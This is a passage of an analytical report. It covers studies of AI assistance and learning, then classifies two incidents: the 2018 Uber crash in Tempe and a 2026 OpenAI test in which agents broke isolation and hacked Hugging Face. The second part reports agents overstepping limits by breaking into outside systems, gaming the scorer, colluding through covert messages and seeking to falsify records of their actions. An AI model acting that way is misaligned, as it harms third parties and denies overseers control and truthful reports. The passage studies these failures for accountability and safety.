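People who remember less after working with AI may have learned less in the first place or forgotten more since. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who did a programming task with AI and 26 who did it without. The AI group got higher grades for the task (89 per cent against 69) but lower scores on a retention quiz immediately afterwards (41 per cent against 53). After 48 hours, the quiz scores were 39 and 52 per cent. The gap had hardly changed, so the students with AI had learned less but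 did not forget faster.

The quiz measured failure to learn almost directly, but part of it favoured the group without AI. It asked students to recall a line from their own submission, which is harder for students whose code AI wrote. A student might forget the line and still know how to write a working one.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a three-phase study in which people solved logic puzzles, with AI help available only in the second phase. People who never asked for help improved substantially from the first phase to the third. In the third phase they solved 3.86 items a minute, against 3.42 for those who had asked. The researchers varied the cost of help at random, but participants decided whether to ask, and people who find puzzles hard are probably more likely to ask.

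Players in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) did better at a game while AI was helping, but had no reliable advantage afterwards. Among players who had used AI, those who did best with it tended to do worse without it (correlation about −0.31). A training manager who uses assisted scores to identify the best learners could therefore choose the wrong people.

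The table brings together the main studies with an unaided test.

| Study | Participants | Time with AI | Unaided test | Result compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | Up to 35 minutes | Quiz on a new library | 50% against 67% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults in three experiments | Under 15 minutes | Fractions or reading | 6 to 17 points lower |
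| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school students | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Mathematics exam | Open chatbot 17% lower; guided tutor about equal |
| Nottingham trial | 572 university students | About 20 minutes | Esperanto | With advice, 0.86 standard deviations higher; without, 0.09 higher |
| Codex trial | 69 learners aged 10 to 17 | Ten sessions | Python, at once and after a week | About equal at once; 0.41 standard deviations higher after a week |
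| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 programming students | One task | Retention quiz, at once and after 48 hours | 41% against 53%, then 39% against 52% |
| Chassagnon and colleagues | 8 trainee radiologists | 200 chest X-rays | Reading chest X-rays | No effective learning benefit |

### Features that protect learning

Tools that give hints and withhold answers probably protect learning, but the Turkish trial did not test that feature on its own. The guided tutor also had correct solutions and teachers' notes, so its accuracy may have helped. A better test would give both versions the same solutions and notes and let only one reveal the answer.

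Advice to users is cheaper, and the Nottingham trial suggests that it can work well. Liu and colleagues, however, argue that measures aimed at users will be only "band-aids", because people will be constantly tempted to hand work over to an assistant that answers everything. The trial result and this argument could both be right if the effect of advice fades. A student can follow a page of advice for 20 minutes, but an employee with a deadline may ignore it by the second week.

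Learners also seem to need the chance to make mistakes. If an assistant fixes every error before the engineer has read it, she loses the practice that would have taught her to debug. Retyping the AI's code does not appear to be a substitute. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who retyped it by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

Explaining one's reasoning may also help. In the game study, players who thought aloud in at least 40 per cent of their turns with AI finished unaided games with an average of 1.78 more discs than people who had played without AI. However, these players chose to think aloud, and careful players may be more inclined to do so.

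In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, while those who used it in ways associated with high scores took 22 to 24 minutes. An employer that rewards only speed will encourage the styles associated with low scores. If it wants its staff to be able to check the AI's work later, it will have to set aside time for learning.

### From minutes to years

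None of these trials shows that an experienced professional loses an established skill. Liu and colleagues came closest, since their participants could already do simple fractions, but a worse score after a few minutes might just mean that people had not warmed up. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that such experiments do not establish durable skill loss. It cites work by Karny and colleagues, who found that AI helped people while they had it and detected neither a loss nor a gain in skill afterwards.

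The evidence is also limited by low stakes. Shen and Tamkin paid their engineers a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. An engineer who needed Trio for her job would have more reason to read the code and more chances to return to it. But the Turkish students had grades at stake and still learned less with the open chatbot, so stakes alone do not prevent the loss of learning.

Few researchers have tested people long after the AI help ended. The longest delay in the table is a week, and the AI group was ahead in that study. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui that found lasting deficits among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. Small losses in each session could add up over a degree, or students could learn to use the tools better after a bad exam.

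Companies' usage records cover longer periods but do not show what people can do without AI. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) proposes testing consenting users' skills without AI and linking the results to their usage records, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Such a study could follow trainees into their first jobs, but people who agree to have their skills tested may also take more care than most to maintain them.

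## How well the categories separate: two incidents classified several ways

The hypothetical triage failures are easy to classify because each has one main cause, but real incidents often have several. Investigators have documented two such incidents in enough detail to test the categories: the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and a break-in by AI agents during a test in July 2026.

### The Tempe crash

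On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The times below are in seconds before impact.

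- *5.6*: The radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away, and the system classifies her as a vehicle.
- *5.2 to 2.6*: The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then changes to "bicycle".
- *1.5*: The system again classifies her as "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her.
- *1.2*: It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system holds back braking for one second.
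- *0.2*: The pause ends. The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown.
- *0.02*: The driver takes the wheel. The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the driver brakes 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted where the object would go. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as something new that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. The designers had also not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. MITRE simplifies this a little when it says that the car could recognise pedestrians only in or near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the system could identify pedestrians elsewhere and might predict that they would cross, but only if it tracked them consistently as pedestrians.

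The braking rules explain the last second. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second, and its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The deceleration needed to stop in that distance is:

a = v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², although police found that the car could brake at about 9 on that road. The system braked hard only if doing so would prevent a collision, so it didn't brake hard to make this one less severe. Uber said it had introduced the one-second pause because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. Removing the pause alone would probably have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation that includes this limit suggests the car would still have hit Herzberg at about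 35 miles per hour.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

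### The driver and her employer

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It found no lack of experience or knowledge, and she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, so there is no sign of deskilling.

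The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency is only part of the explanation, because she also chose to play a television show. But she might not have done so if the car had needed her help more often.

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. After a new tablet made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person and said this allowed it to run more test vehicles. Other companies, such as Cruise, an affiliate of General Motors, used two safety drivers, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the footage. It had evidence of the problem before the crash, because it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

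The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

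### Facts with no category

The table classifies the main facts of the crash under Yampolskiy's matrix, Hoffmann's six mechanisms and the three categories of human-caused failure. "Dropped" means the scheme doesn't cover the fact.

| Fact | Yampolskiy's matrix | Hoffmann's mechanisms | Three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software did not allow for jaywalkers and ignored earlier positions | By mistake, before deployment | AI failure | Defect |
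| The system withheld hard braking that could only reduce the impact | By mistake, before deployment | AI failure | Misspecified objective |
| Uber's system switched off the Volvo's emergency braking | By mistake, before deployment | Dropped | No clear place |
| The driver was looking at her phone | Dropped | Failure of human oversight | Complacency, under the third category |
| Uber removed the second operator and rarely checked footage | Dropped | Failure of human oversight, if the coder looks beyond the driver | Only as background to complacency |
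| Arizona did not vet tests before they began | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Yampolskiy's matrix loses the most detail because it classifies only how the machine became dangerous. It also puts three faults that need different repairs in one cell. The timing is debatable too, since a test car on a public road is still in development but can already kill someone. Yampolskiy accepts that problems can arise at both stages and that most could fit several categories, but he lists each under the one he considers most likely.

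Hoffmann's mechanisms cover both the software and the driver. Someone classifying the crash could record "failure of human oversight" without noticing that Uber had cut the number of people in the car from two to one, because the label fits both the driver's conduct and Uber's staffing decision.

The three categories separate the two software problems, but not cleanly. The braking rule was not a defect, because it did what its designers meant. Uber abandoned it after the crash, which suggests that the designers had misjudged its effects. The omission of jaywalkers resembles the missing sepsis code, but Uber trained its drivers to look out for jaywalkers, so somebody at the company knew about them. If the designers deliberately left jaywalkers to the driver, the omission was an accepted risk, not a defect. The NTSB's findings do not settle whether they did.

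### A break-in during a test

The Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Some agents reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report that August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had not intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

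METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

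The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they described these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The attack's existence and rough scale are well supported, but the attacking agents' reasons are less certain.

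### Isolation, scoring and behaviour

Faulty isolation has the strongest evidence. OpenAI had designed the environment to control the agents' internet access, and the agents got round those controls, so this was a defect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving one another notes, and some had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

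The objective also contributed. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. The test's developers had accidentally included such tasks because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. In the earlier formula, U = V + E, the real achievement V is zero on an impossible task, so any passing score is entirely error. An agent that pursues a passing score therefore can't get one honestly.

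Accounts of the agents' aim have changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. An analyst who classified the incident in July would probably have recorded an attempt to steal answers, while the August evidence points more towards a scoring problem. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had not built in that check.

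A scorer that only measures performance doesn't train an agent to pursue the score by any means, so earlier training must be part of the explanation. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents had unintended access to the internet and to one another's messages. That doesn't prove that training rewarded the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the planned remedies address the cause.

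The agents' behaviour is the hardest part to call a human failure. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. People caused this behaviour in the broad sense that they trained the models, but that is equally true of good behaviour and doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

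A more useful test is whether someone could have identified a choice to change from what they knew before the incident. Faulty isolation meets this test easily, and the impossible tasks meet it in part. Before May, OpenAI's staff probably had little reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate on an attack. They had more reason afterwards, because an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages. A developer that ignores the same behaviour next time will have a much weaker claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

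Giving each cause a percentage of the responsibility would be misleading. Effective isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried. Solvable tasks might have removed most of the agents' reason to cheat, and agents that stayed within their tasks would have done no damage even with faulty isolation. If the break-in needed all three causes, each is fully responsible under the but-for test, so the shares add up to 300 per cent.

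This incident fits poorly into existing schemes. Yampolskiy considered an unsafe AI that developers were testing in a laboratory, but he imagined outsiders helping it to escape. He also warned that groups of AIs could be dangerous even if each was safe alone, but he classified this danger under self-improving systems after deployment. Hoffmann's chain of harm starts with deployment, and her category "attacks on AI systems" covers attacks against AI, not by it. Wang and colleagues include only deployed agents. A strict coder would therefore exclude the incident from both Hoffmann's study and Wang's, even though the agents broke into another company's systems.

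### Competition, systems and blame

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), argued that sorting risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm and hides structural causes further back, such as competition that makes companies less careful. They gave the Tempe crash as an example, linking the disabled emergency braking to engineers' fear of looking worse than competitors.

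The table supports part of their criticism, since all three schemes leave out Arizona's failure to vet tests. The evidence on competition is weaker. The NTSB reported technical reasons for switching off the Volvo's braking, and Cruise faced the same competition but kept two people in its cars. Competition may have made Uber's choice more tempting without forcing it. The two August reports on the Hugging Face incident focus on technical lessons and the agents' behaviour, so they are poor evidence for or against the role of commercial pressure.

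A structural cause also needs a remedy that somebody can carry out. An engineer can do little about "competition", but a state can require companies to show how they will manage inattentive drivers before it lets them test, as the NTSB recommended to Arizona. A classification could account for this by also recording regulators' choices.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson objects to the search for a root cause. She treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, including its managers and regulators as well as its machines. The root cause an investigator names depends on where they chose to stop looking. Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in ways that nobody checked.

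The Tempe crash fits her argument well. The braking rule relied on an alert driver, but the staffing decision removed the person most likely to notice that the driver wasn't alert. The system also didn't warn the driver when the one-second pause began. Someone who reviewed the two decisions separately might have approved both.

Her objection is decisive against a scheme that allows only one cause, but it is less damaging to the three categories, because an analyst can ask their questions about each cause in turn. Her approach also needs the kind of evidence that the NTSB collected, which an analyst with 700 newspaper reports doesn't have. For large collections of incidents, a rough classification may be the best available, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation.

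In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that responsibility for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

The legal outcome in Tempe follows this pattern, as the courts convicted only the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB also named her first, although by law its investigations don't assign blame. But she is not a pure example, because she was breaking a rule she had been taught and would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching. One can hold her responsible and still think the company, which knew its drivers used phones, was treated too leniently.

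With AI agents, people could blame the machine instead. Saying that the agents "went rogue" moves attention away from the people who built the isolation and decided to continue testing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even if he is right, OpenAI could still have been negligent.

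### One label or several

If each incident could have only one label, the Tempe crash would count either as an AI failure or as a failure of human oversight. Two coders who accepted every fact in the NTSB's report could choose different labels, and a measure of agreement would count the difference as an error by one of them. A rule such as "choose the cause closest to the harm" would make coders more consistent, but it would also reproduce Elish's problem in the data because it would tend to select the operator as the cause.

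Giving each incident as many labels as apply preserves more information than giving it only one. Wang and colleagues labelled each incident with every failure mode that the reports supported, and their counts add up to 1,142 labels for 695 incidents, or about 1.6 each. With one label per incident, they would have discarded 447 labels, or 39 per cent of the total.

However, a list doesn't rank causes by importance. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators identified nearly four possible technical causes per incident, which is too many for a busy manager to act on. A list also doesn't show how causes combine. "AI failure" and "failure of human oversight" are both correct for Tempe, but listing both still omits that the braking rule depended on the driver.

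It is usually better to give an incident several labels, provided the analyst states the evidence for each one and identifies who could have acted differently. For Tempe, an analyst could add one sentence saying that the software left emergencies to a driver whom nobody was checking. Anyone counting the labels should then report the share of incidents with each one, and these shares can total more than 100 per cent.

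### Whether the category predicts the remedy

In some of the earlier cases, the category alone would have been enough to find a remedy that worked: using the correct version of the formula for one Arkansas plaintiff, giving the care-management algorithm a new target, assigning no points to angry reactions at Facebook, and withdrawing OpenAI's flattering update.

The category was less helpful in other cases. A judge barred the Arkansas formula because public notice had been inadequate, and a pharmacists' routine seems to have made Epic's weak alerts useful. Tesla's recall addressed inattentive drivers directly, but regulators doubted it had worked.

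Tempe shows why complacency in particular is a poor guide to remedies. The best-tested remedy was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would have helped whether or not the driver was attentive, but classifying the crash as complacency directs attention to making her more attentive. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept that braking on, changed its software, put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but a developer's simulation of a crash it has already studied is only weak evidence about the next one. Uber also made the changes together and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, so a safe record there would not show which change had helped.

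A correct but incomplete label can mislead, as it did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. In early July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They treated this as a security problem, blocked the weakness the agents had used and restricted what agents could do in the service. The leaders of the response did not realise at the time how important the messages between agents were. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began using a different weakness in the same service. OpenAI's later plan covers monitoring, model training and incident response as well as security.
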